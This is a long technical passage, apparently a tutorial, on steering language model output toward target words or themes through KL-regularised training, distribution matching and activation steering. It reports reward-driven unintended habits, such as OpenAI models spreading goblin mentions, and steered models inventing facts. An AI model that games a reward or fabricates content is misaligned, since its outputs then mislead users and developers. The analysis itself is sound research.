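The first term is a constant, and the second is zero only when π equals p. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this kind of training therefore aims at a definite distribution, which people can examine before they train anything. For a presence score, the baseline and β determine the share of texts that would contain the word if training worked perfectly:

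| β | λ | Baseline 10% | Baseline 0.7% ("US") | Baseline 0.006% ("amusing") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 94% | 51% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.96% | 99.4% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.997% |

So a β that works well for a common theme can leave a rare word almost as rare as before. It is better to measure the baseline, calculate the λ that gives the desired share, and set β to 1/λ.

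A small β does little harm to the ideal distribution when all acceptable texts have the same reward, because the tilt preserves their relative probabilities. Graded rewards are riskier. If two texts were equally probable before training, a reward advantage of ΔR makes one e^{ΔR/β} times as probable as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than 10⁴³. Using raw classifier scores as rewards can therefore concentrate nearly all the probability on the top-scoring text, so it is safer to give every text above a cut-off score the same reward. Rewarding each use of a target word has the same problem. With a reward of 1 per use and β = 0.1, every extra "simmer" would multiply a text's relative probability by about 22,000.

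### Train toward a chosen distribution

Khalifa and colleagues do not maximise a reward at all. Their method fixes the target distribution first and then trains the model to imitate it:

1. Write down the target P(x). If every text must contain the word, P(x) is a(x)φ(x), which keeps the unsteered probability of texts with the word and removes the rest. If the target is a share, P(x) is a(x)e^{λφ(x)}.
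2. For a share, estimate λ from a weighted batch of unsteered texts. They used a batch of 20,000.
3. Draw texts from a proposal model q, which at first is the unsteered model, and give each text the weight P(x)/q(x).
4. Adjust the model in training to raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
5. From time to time, estimate whether the model in training is closer to the target than q is. If so, use it as the new q.

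Dividing by q prevents the runaway growth seen with REINFORCE. In REINFORCE, the total push on a text is its reward times how often the model produces it, so common texts are reinforced more and more. Dividing by q makes the total push q(x) × P(x)/q(x), which equals P(x) no matter how often q produces the text.

Suppose the unsteered model writes a particular soup sentence in 9 percent of texts and a particular oven sentence in 1 percent, and the proposal has drifted to 60 and 2 percent. Dividing the original rates by the proposal's rates gives weights of 0.15 for the soup sentence and 0.5 for the oven sentence. Each oven text therefore counts more than three times as much as each soup text, which pulls the model back toward the original ratio of nine to one.

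The fifth step speeds up training for rare words, because each new proposal q produces the word more often than the last. In tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", training was much slower when q stayed fixed, and the difference was larger for rarer words.

### Seventeen targets on GPT-2

The experiments used the 17 scores introduced earlier, which were based on words, word lists and classifiers, with texts of 25 or 40 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three baselines: REINFORCE, REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward, and a 2019 method by Ziegler and colleagues that uses a KL penalty.

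| Method | Result over the 17 targets |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Very high share of texts on target, with words repeated inside each text |
| REINFORCE with P(x) as reward | In most cases, nearly all texts the same |
| KL penalty | Slightly more texts on target than distribution matching, less stable, little variety between texts in 5 of 17 cases |
| Distribution matching | Closest to GPT-2 and most varied, but below 100 percent on target |

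The second baseline failed most strikingly on the "very positive" classifier. All 10,000 sampled texts were "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The reward, P(x), is highest for the acceptable text that the unsteered model is most likely to produce, so a model maximizes its reward by always writing that text. This one is probably a stock line from news sites. It is fluent and positive, so someone who read only one output would find nothing wrong.

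With the KL penalty, the same sentence made up 4,418 of the 10,000 texts, and another newspaper appeal made up 3,560. The ideal tilt keeps acceptable texts in their original proportions, so it would not produce this repetition. Training therefore cannot have reached its optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the untrained model already preferred. The optimal solution would have kept that preference at its original strength.

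The penalty can also make a target unreachable. Khalifa and colleagues print eight samples from this baseline for the target word "Wikileaks", and none of them contains it. Training began with β = 0.2, at which even the ideal model would use the word in only 1.2 percent of texts. The program then adjusted β toward a divergence of 6 nats. That divergence allows the word in at most about 70 percent of texts, while getting it into every text requires 9.4 nats.

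From the same short openings, 56 percent of the texts from the model trained with distribution matching were positive, compared with 52 percent for Plug and Play, which adjusts activations at every token. The trained model's texts also had lower perplexity, at 13.5 against 29.3.

### Why training stops short of 100 percent

Khalifa and colleagues wanted to know whether their training rule was the reason some outputs lacked the target word, so they tried ordinary fine-tuning on about 4,100 GPT-2 texts that all contained "amazing". When the model was best at predicting new texts of this kind, only 56 percent of its own outputs contained the word. Longer training raised that share, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

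A likely reason is that the exact next-token formula is hard to learn, because the push toward a missing word has to grow from almost none to nearly forcing the word as the text approaches its end. Since a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, there is always some chance that the model will miss the word.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the model partially and discard the texts that lack the target word. They used the same training rule on Gemma-2B but began with a model prompted to write "amazing", so that the first batches already contained many texts with the word. Training raised the share of texts with the word from 0.23 to 41.6 percent, which cut the average number of samples needed per accepted text from 435 to 2.4.

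The accepted texts were almost as varied as those from exact conditioning, with an average similarity of 0.372 compared with 0.365. For the stories with happy endings, the acceptance rate rose from 0.5 to 30.6 percent.

Kim and colleagues also proved a formula that helps to decide how much training is enough. If g is the ideal distribution, a′ the trained model and g′ what remains after discarding misses, then

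$$D_{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = D_{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \ln(\text{acceptance rate})$$

The first term on the right measures how distorted the accepted texts are, and the second measures wasted draws. Prompting alone had a high acceptance rate but a large distortion, so it looked more efficient than it was.

### Aim for a share: the biographies

Khalifa and colleagues used their GPT-2 model of Wikipedia biographies for targets that set what share of the biographies should be of a given kind. A program counted a biography as about a woman if enough of its pronouns were female, and used word lists to assign professions. One run had a target only for women, and another had targets for four fields at once.

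| Run | Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four targets | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Four targets | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Four targets | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Four targets | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All the shares moved toward their targets, and business, which was already near its target, stayed near it. Science finished furthest from its target even though its odds rose the most, about 17-fold compared with less than fourfold for art.

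Part of the gap may come from the method's second step, the search for λ, which stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single target, that allows an error of 10 percentage points, so the run for women could have been training the model toward 40 percent.

In four further runs, the target was for every biography to be from one field and half to be about women. Sports biographies reached 92.9 percent and science biographies 74.7 percent, while the share about women ended between 28.8 and 37.7 percent. The texts were not always coherent. One printed biography introduces "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continues with "he". The science word list also included "student", so some biographies counted as science may not have been about scientists.

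### What newer methods add

These 2020 results come from a model with 117 million parameters. More recently, researchers have kept the idea of a target distribution and tried to fix the collapse in ordinary reinforcement learning.

GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for each acceptable text, with larger bonuses for texts that were less probable before training. In a test on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 with an ordinary method to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides the reward by the current probability of the outcome, so a success that occurs 10 percent of the time counts nine times as much as one that occurs 90 percent.

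Both changes suit a reward that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. They could work very badly with a presence score, which is as high for "soup soup soup" as for a good story containing "soup". Far more nonsensical texts than sensible ones contain the word, so making them all equally likely would produce mostly nonsense. The plain tilt avoids this by keeping their relative probabilities from the unsteered model.

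*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model toward a target share for each category of text by rewarding categories that are in short supply. The model writes a group of texts for each prompt, and each text's reward is its category's target share minus that category's share of the group. If half the texts should mention cooking and only 4 of 16 do, those 4 each get a reward of 0.25 and the other 12 each get −0.25. A version based on logarithms gives 0.69 and −0.41, and it usually came closest to the target when the model also had to solve problems correctly.

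Researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems in five languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When the target was an equal share for each language, the model's output matched it closely. Trained only for correctness, the model drifted toward one language but solved between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points more of the problems.

Earlier fine-tuning had already brought the shares near to equal, which makes the close match less impressive. In some runs, a wanted category fell below 2 percent. A category that is missing from a group gets no reward, so the method has no direct way to bring it back. A rare word would have the same problem. The category reward would also not penalize repeating one sentence about soup in half of all texts.

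Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, add a new token to the vocabulary for each category. The model first draws one of these tokens, with probabilities trained to match the target shares, and then writes a text to fit it. They tested this by controlling gender, race and sentiment in texts about people in various occupations. The table gives the average difference between actual and target shares, so lower is better.

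| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Prompt that states the target shares | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| Preference training | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning on texts in the right proportions | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| New tokens | 0.085 | 0.116 |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. When the target was equal numbers of men and women, its error was 0.500 with all four models tested, meaning that all the texts for any one occupation were about the same gender. A pair can teach a model that one text is better than another, but an equal split is a property of the whole collection of texts.

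Plain fine-tuning on texts with the desired proportions did much better, and it beat the new tokens on Llama 3.1 8B when the goal was equal numbers of men and women. It is a sensible first attempt for anyone who can collect the texts. Someone who only wants cooking in half of all stories may need no training, since a program can add that request to each prompt with 50% probability.

Rare words may still be difficult. One task in *PosteriorBench* (2026), which compares ways of sampling texts that meet a condition, is to write a book review that contains "goblin". The unsteered model produces such a review about once in 9,000 attempts. Most of the printed samples discuss *The Old Man and the Sea*, but the one from Khalifa and colleagues' method begins "The Old Man of the Sailsnake: A Sea Goblin's Guide to Morality and Passion". It includes the required word but is no longer about the book,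 though one sample is little evidence of how the method performs on average.

### The goblins: steering by accident

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins unusually often, though no one had intended it. The company first measured this after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for a count of both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

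The formula for the tilt suggests how a small bias in a reward could do this. A rise of 175 percent is a factor of 2.75, which requires a reward advantage of about 1.01β, or about 0.05 when β = 0.05. People reading scored examples would easily miss an advantage that small. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI's account gives neither β nor the size of the advantage.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to the "Nerdy" personality, which produced two-thirds of goblin mentions. The personality's prompt called for "playful use of language", which explained some of the mentions. To look for another cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out at once because it usually scored the outputs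 with creatures higher.

Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Some of the playful outputs that earned high rewards contained a goblin, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Fine-tuning on some of its outputs then strengthened the habit.

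The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. That fits the proposed loop, although it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 but fixed the training too late for GPT-5.5, so Codex needed the instruction about goblins. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. This works because the tendency is still in the weights.

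Such a habit can also cause errors. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learned to write programs with many helper functions because those programs had earned high rewards. It then used so many that the function name it declared no longer matched any function in the program. A separate count of mismatched names revealed the problem, which the overall reward had not shown.

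Anyone who trains a model to use cooking words under one system prompt should also count those words under other prompts throughout training. Before training, it is also worth checking the reward on pairs of texts that differ only in a word the reward should ignore.

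## Set the strength and keep the text coherent

Further training builds the size of the effect into the model's weights, but with a steering vector, the user has to choose the strength and can change it from one text to the next. If the strength is too low, Mara goes on thinking about her letter, and if it is too high, the text becomes "simmer simmer simmer". Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, calculated the effect of strengths between these extremes for the difference-of-means vector.

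### Steering in a simplified model

Real language models are too complicated to solve exactly, so the analysis uses a simpler model. Its vocabulary divides into separate groups, such as cooking words and weather words. All the text so far comes from one group, and the next token is more probable if it belongs to that group too. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly, and it has no layers between the steered activation and the logits. Real texts mix themes, so the results are a better guide to the shape of the effects than to their size.

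Everything depends on a number that they call a token's log-odds:

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{with}} \ln a(z \mid c) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{without}} \ln a(z \mid c)$$

a(z | c) is the unsteered probability of token z after text c, and q is the number of texts in each set. If "soup" is typically 7.4 times as probable after the cooking texts as after the others, its log-odds is ln 7.4, or about 2.

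In this model a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant. Adding γ times the steering vector to the activation therefore adds γM(z) to the logit of each token z, again apart from a constant, and the steered probability is

$$p_\gamma(z \mid c) = \frac{a(z \mid c)\,e^{\gamma M(z)}}{Z}$$

This is the same exponential tilt applied to single tokens, with the log-odds as the score and the steering strength as the multiplier. The main results for the simplified model follow from it.

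### Most tokens rise and then fall

As the strength grows, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\ln p_\gamma(z) = M(z) - \bar M(\gamma)$$

where M̄(γ) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds is above this average and loses probability once it is below. The average keeps rising, because steering moves probability toward tokens with high log-odds, so it overtakes one token after another. Only the tokens with the very highest log-odds keep gaining, and those with the very lowest fall from the start.

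Take the five candidates for Mara's next thought, and suppose that "oven" has a log-odds of 3, "soup" 2 and the other three 0:

| Strength | "letter", "journey" and "weather" together | "soup" | "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 12% | 88% |

"Soup" peaks at 30 percent, at a strength of about 1.5, and then "oven" replaces it. The unsteered model gave "soup" a higher probability than "oven", but at high strength the log-odds outweigh that difference. The text would then keep repeating the same one or two cooking words.

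Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of tokens outside the target group peak at lower strengths than those of tokens inside it. They suggest that the useful strengths are those at which the target tokens have become more likely but a few of them do not yet take nearly all the probability. The strength at which each token's probability peaks depends on the text so far, so no single strength is best at every position in the text.

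### The target group follows an S-curve

As the strength increases, the probability of the target group only rises, even though single tokens rise and fall. If every token in the group has a log-odds g above that of all other tokens, a strength of γ raises the group's probability exactly as a logit bias of gγ would. The curve is S-shaped, flat at first, steepest where the group reaches 50 percent, and flat again near 100 percent. With a starting probability of 10 percent and g = 2, the group reaches 45 percent at a strength of 1, 86 percent at 2 and 98 percent at 3.

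The general result covers groups whose tokens differ in log-odds. The average change per token in a group C is

$$\Delta p(C) = \frac{1}{2|C|}\left(\tanh\frac{\nu(\gamma)+k}{2} - k'\right)$$

where |C| is the number of tokens in the group, ν depends on the strength, k and k′ are constants for the group and the text so far, and tanh is itself an S-shaped function. For most other groups, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability returns to its unsteered value at extreme strength. Their own formula for the limit sends it to zero, though, and so does the tilt.

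### Prediction gets worse with the square of the strength

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln P over the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this loss. For small strengths, steering raises the loss by

$$\Delta L(\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma^2 \sum_c f(c)\,\mathrm{Var}_c(M) + o(\gamma^2)$$

where f(c) is the share of the training data in which the text so far is c, Var_c(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the tokens that might follow it, and o(γ²) stands for a remainder that becomes negligible near zero. There is no term in γ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat.

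Suppose that a group with 10 percent of the probability has a log-odds of 2 and everything else has 0. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2², or 0.36, so the formula gives 0.18γ². The exact loss in this case is

$$\Delta L(\gamma) = \ln\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{2\gamma}\right) - 0.2\,\gamma$$

| Strength | Group's probability | Loss by the formula | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 0.011 | 0.013 |
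| 0.5 | 23% | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.72 | 1.45 |

A perplexity of 10 would rise to 10.6 at a strength of 0.5, to 13.4 at 1 and to 43 at 2. The formula increasingly underestimates this rise because it uses the variance before steering. As the group grows from 10 to 50 percent, the variance rises from 0.36 to 1, and the loss climbs faster than the formula predicts. So a calculation made at low strength will tend to underestimate the damage at high strength when the target group is rare.

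The theorem concerns the average over all the text a model was trained on, and that average can get worse while the prediction of some passages improves. It is therefore consistent with the weddings vector, which improved GPT-2-XL's predictions of wedding-related sentences. In the worked example at a strength of 0.5, steering lowers the loss by 0.84 nats when the next token is from the group and raises it by 0.16 nats otherwise. The steered model therefore predicts a passage better than the unsteered model if more than 16 percent of the passage's tokens come from the group.

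The threshold is much lower for a rarer group. If the group has a probability of 1 percent at each position, one target token in 59 is enough. The added loss on other text also falls, to 0.017 nats per token, which fits the finding that the weddings vector left perplexity on unrelated sentences about the same. Extra probability on wedding words lowers perplexity on sentences full of them, but those sentences cannot be identified in advance.

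### At extreme strength the prompt stops mattering

Real models rescale each activation to a standard length before they calculate the logits. For example, two prompts might produce the two-number activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and the steering vector might be (1, 0). Without steering, rescaling to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are at right angles. With steering at a strength of 100, it gives (0.999, 0.039) and (1.000, 0.031), so the model calculates nearly the same logits for both prompts.

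Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens in a full transformer, the usual architecture of language models, if the vector is added at every position. The later layers add their own contributions, but those stay bounded because each layer rescales its input too. As the steering strength grows, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. In that limit, the model draws every token from the same fixed set of probabilities, regardless of the prompt and what it has written so far. The loss levels off because the predictions no longer use any information about the text.

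### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using 12 themes that included joy, evil, mathematics and medicine. For each theme, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. For texts without the theme, they used either texts on its opposite or texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. Vectors computed from ten texts of each kind also worked.

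Single tokens rose and fell in probability across models and themes. At a strength of 200, far past any useful setting, the most probable tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for medicine included "cardiovascular" and "clinical". Tokens also rose and fell when the vector was added at an early layer, but fewer of them were related to the theme.

They measured the loss on a million tokens of ordinary web text. In all the models, the loss rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

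The S-curve was less reliable. At each strength, Gemma 3 12B judged whether the theme was present in 32 continuations of 12 prompts. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but for some layers and themes the share of continuations with the theme dropped over a range of strengths, because the most probable token had become a full stop or a dash. The simplified model doesn't include tokens like these, which belong to no theme. Themes that are hard to recognise, such as lying, also gave less regular curves than joy did.

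Some of the irregularities came from the judge. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the share jumped early, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction with examples of near misses removed most of the early jump. Under the usual instruction, the judge also accepted any word linked to the theme, even in a sentence that made no sense. The text about simmering soup would have passed, so these curves measure how much of the theme was present but not whether the text was coherent.

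### Choose the strength in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a procedure from these results:

1. Find the largest strength at which the model has not yet clearly broken down. Signs of a breakdown are that a few tokens hold most of the probability, or that the output is nearly the same for every prompt.
2. Below that limit, pick the strength with the most of the theme among those that keep the loss in quality within a set budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

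The first step only requires generating a few texts from several unrelated prompts, doubling the strength each time. If stories about a train, a lawsuit and a birthday all turn into the same list of ingredients, the strength has passed the limit.

The square law can shorten the second step. In the worked example, the loss at a strength of 0.25 is 0.013 nats. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, a budget of 0.1 nats allows a strength of about 0.7. The true loss at 0.7 is 0.127 nats, which exceeds the budget, so the estimate is a good starting point for measurement but not a safe final answer.

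However, a cross-entropy budget has the same weakness as the perplexity test of the weddings vector, because both are measured on text that people wrote rather than text the steered model generates. The budget should therefore include at least one measure taken on generated text.

The search has to be repeated for each model and vector because strengths don't carry over. But an unscaled difference of means has a natural unit. A strength of 1 moves an average text without the theme to the same position along the vector as the average text with the theme.

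### Compare the rule with measured curves

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how steering affects whole texts. They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts and used them to steer 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarized news articles, conversations and scientific papers. They tested 11 strengths from −5 to 5.

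Topic scores changed little between steering strengths of −1 and 1, rose faster up to 2, and were lower at 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average score was 0.14 without steering, 0.16 at a strength of 1 and 0.25 at 2. A prompt that asked for the topic also gave 0.16. The slow start and faster rise match the lower half of an S-curve. The fall at 5 doesn't fit the curve, because the target group's probability should never decrease as strength increases. But by then the text had broken down, and the topic scores fell with it. An and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they varied a logit bias.

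Quality fell as the strength rose. The models first invented facts that suited the target. When steered toward positive sentiment, for example, they added happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Steering sentiment caused more invention than steering readability, and larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, overlap with reference summaries was steady for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and declined outside that range.

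The two-step rule works on these curves if the budget measures the right thing. The first step can only place the limit between 2 and 5, because Braun and colleagues tested no strengths in between, and the second would give a strength of 1.5 to 2. But a summary with an invented happy ending can be fluent, on topic and easy to predict, so neither perplexity nor a count of repeated phrases would reveal the error. Invented details like a pot of soup are harmless in a story about Mara, but anyone who steers factual text needs to compare it with the source to catch them.

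*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) gives curves for vectors built from sparse autoencoder features. Models wrote one question about a debating topic, and the vector alone determined its type, such as a question about causes, consequences or alternatives. Another model classified each question into one of seven types and scored its fluency and form from 0 to 5.

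In Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the strength raised the share of questions of the intended type for all seven types, but large strengths lowered the fluency and form score. The highest share was above 90 percent for four types, about 70 percent for two and about 60 percent for one. Quality fell at lower strengths for questions about causes and about evidence than for the other types.

Morise then applied what amounts to the second step of the rule to Gemma 2 9B, choosing for each type the strength that worked best while scoring at least 4.9 for fluency and form. With the vector at layer 31 of 42, between 80 and 100 percent of the questions were of the intended type. For questions about scope, the share was 93 percent at layer 31 but only 64 percent at layer 20 under the same limit. Changing the layer can therefore achieve more than any change of strength. However, a single question is so short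 that it has little chance to become incoherent.

Morise built the vectors by choosing features one by one to bring the model's pattern of active features closer to that of the target texts. As a precaution, Morise excluded any feature that would have moved the pattern too far from that of general text. Loosening this limit did not always improve steering, and tightening it did not always make the text more fluent, so the limit has to be tuned separately.

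### Push hardest where it helps most

If the best strength depends on the text so far, a program can adjust it during generation. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, work out how for diffusion language models, which start from a masked or scrambled text and refine all its positions together over many steps. Suppose that a push of strength γ_t at step t adds s_tγ_t to the theme and costs ½c_tγ_t² in quality, which is the square law again. The task is to

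$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t\gamma_t^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t s_t\gamma_t \ge E$$

where E is the required amount of the theme. The solution makes γ_t proportional to s_t/c_t, the gain per unit of cost. With two steps of equal cost, one of which gains five times as much from a push as the other, this schedule reaches the same total as equal pushes at 31 percent less cost. If both steps gain equally, it saves nothing.

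In one small diffusion model, a text's topic was half settled after 2 percent of the steps, and its sentiment after 23 percent. Concentrating the steering on the steps where each property was forming balanced control and quality better than steering equally at every step.

In ordinary language models, the same calculation would apply to positions in the text, but nobody knows the benefit and harm of steering at each position in advance. Several methods therefore use how far the current activation lies along the steering vector to measure how much of the theme it already contains.

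Suppose that on this scale cooking texts average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, other texts average 4, and the boundary between them is 7. The table shows where four adaptive rules and a fixed push of strength 1 would move five activations.

| Before | Fixed push | Push unless above 10 | Push to edge of normal range | Move to target if below 7 | Mirror if below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 10 |
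| 6.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 7.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 13.9 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 21 | 15 | 13.9 | 15 | 15 |

The fixed push moves an activation that is already high for cooking to 18 or 21, values that cooking texts rarely reach. Braun and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, shown in the third column, which skips the push when the activation is already above the average for texts with the property. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the summaries but also weakened control.

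### Stay within the range of normal activations

The fourth column is a one-dimensional version of the method that Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *In-Distribution Steering*. At each position it uses the largest strength that keeps the activation within the normal range for the target:

$$\gamma = \max\{\,\gamma : d(h + \gamma v) \le D\,\}$$

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance from the average target activation, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations vary little. The limit D is the distance within which 95 percent of the target activations lie. Before measuring the distance, the program reduces each activation to the few directions in which the data vary most. The condition is then a quadratic equation in γ, which takes almost no time to solve. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the program uses the strength that brings it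 closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two sets of texts well.

Vogels and colleagues tested this on open-ended answers from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over three behaviours and all six models, it corrected 55 percent of the answers that lacked the desired behaviour, compared with 32 percent for a fixed strength of 1. However, average perplexity was higher than with the fixed strength in every model, for example 4.60 against 4.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. For refusing requests, the fixed strength gave slightly or clearly better control in three of the six models.

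Based on the table, control and perplexity probably both went up because the rule pushes to the edge of the normal range at every position, even where a moderate push would have been enough. It never pushes past that edge.

Adapting the strength does not by itself keep the text coherent. The same experiments included MERA, an earlier method that pushes each activation up to a threshold along the vector. In the refusal test, MERA raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B to 27.53, compared with 5.39 for In-Distribution Steering, and some of Gemma 2 2B's answers became repetitions of "here". Vogels and colleagues attribute this to pushes that were too large. They had calibrated the threshold on a different task, using a set of text messages, and this may have contributed. For cooking, the threshold or range should come from the activations of cooking texts at the same layer.

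### Move only the activations that fall short

The last two columns of the table follow Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They train a simple classifier to find the boundary between activations with and without a property, and leave activations already on the side with the property unchanged. One method moves the other activations to a fixed target, such as the average for texts with the property. The second reflects them across the boundary, keeping their distance from it the same.

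The difference matters near the boundary. The first method raises an activation of 6.9 to 10, while the second barely changes it. Neither method changes an activation of 7.1, even though it is almost the same as 6.9.

They used both methods to restore honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B after a system prompt had told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. They chose the strength that scored highest for honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90 percent of the unsteered model's coherence. All the methods, including a fixed push, restored much of the lost behaviour.

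In ten-turn emotional conversations with Llama, coherence declined under the fixed push but held up under the other two methods. The fixed push also produced the most repeated sentences and phrases, and the mirror method produced the fewest. On three tests of general ability, the fixed push lowered Llama's results even at the setting chosen for that method, while the mirror method preserved them best.

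Moving activations to a target worked nearly as well, except that steering Llama toward honesty reduced its general ability. Herbster and colleagues traced this drop to the position of the boundary. The activations of neutral text, such as exam questions, lay near or below it, so the method treated ordinary tokens as dishonest and moved them.

Steering toward a topic would probably have the same problem. Nearly every token in a story about a late train lies on the non-cooking side of the boundary, so the program would push nearly all of them. Both methods help most after the story has turned to food, when they stop pushing but a fixed vector would continue. Their coherence score also covered only fluency, structure and grammar, so a story that left Mara's bench for no reason would not score lower for it.

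### Repair the activation after the push

Another group of methods accepts the push and then corrects the result. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined three such corrections with vectors from sparse autoencoder features. Norm restoration shrinks the steered activation back to its original length:

$$h' = (h + \gamma v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + \gamma v\rVert}$$

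Clamping keeps each steered feature's activity between fixed limits, here 0 and 40. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

Norm restoration can't correct a push that is far too strong. Pushing the activation (3, 4) by 10 along (1, 0) gives (13, 4), which norm restoration shrinks to about (4.8, 1.5). The activation has its original length again, so the contributions of later layers are not too small relative to it. But the second number, which represents all the other information the model held about the text, has shrunk from 4 to about 1.5.

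Together, the three corrections sharply lowered perplexity and reduced repetition. Eshraghi and colleagues turned them on and off as a set, so it is unclear how much each contributed, though a repetition penalty would reduce repetition regardless of the other two. The penalty can also interfere with steering by word choice, because it discourages a second "soup" in a scene that needs one.

### Steer only some of the tokens

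Their main proposal is to add the vector at each token with a set probability. They tested this for reducing toxicity and for adding fear or sadness. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95 percent of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70 percent kept more than three-quarters of the effect on emotion. For Gemma 2 2B, they reported how reducing toxicity affected text quality: perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens.

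A classifier gave some of the resulting texts a 98 percent chance of expressing fear, but not all of these were well written. One, with half of its tokens steered, contains "I have no idea what the current state of my own health". The fully steered text from the same prompt also has lapses.

Flipping a coin to decide which tokens to steer probably does nothing that a weaker push would not. Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength for steering every token and kept it when they steered fewer, so we would expect less damage. In the worked example with a group at 10 percent, steering half the tokens at a strength of 1 raises the group's average probability to 28 percent at a loss of 0.147 nats. Steering every token at 0.75 raises it to 33 percent for almost the same loss, 0.149 nats. The example ignores how each word affects the next, so it can't settle whether the coin helps, but it suggests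 that the first comparison should be with a lower strength at every token.

They also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so changing one means searching for the other again. Steering a single token is unlikely to be enough, because when Morise added a vector at only one token, little of the change in the model's internal state carried over to the next.

### Let the model discard what does not fit

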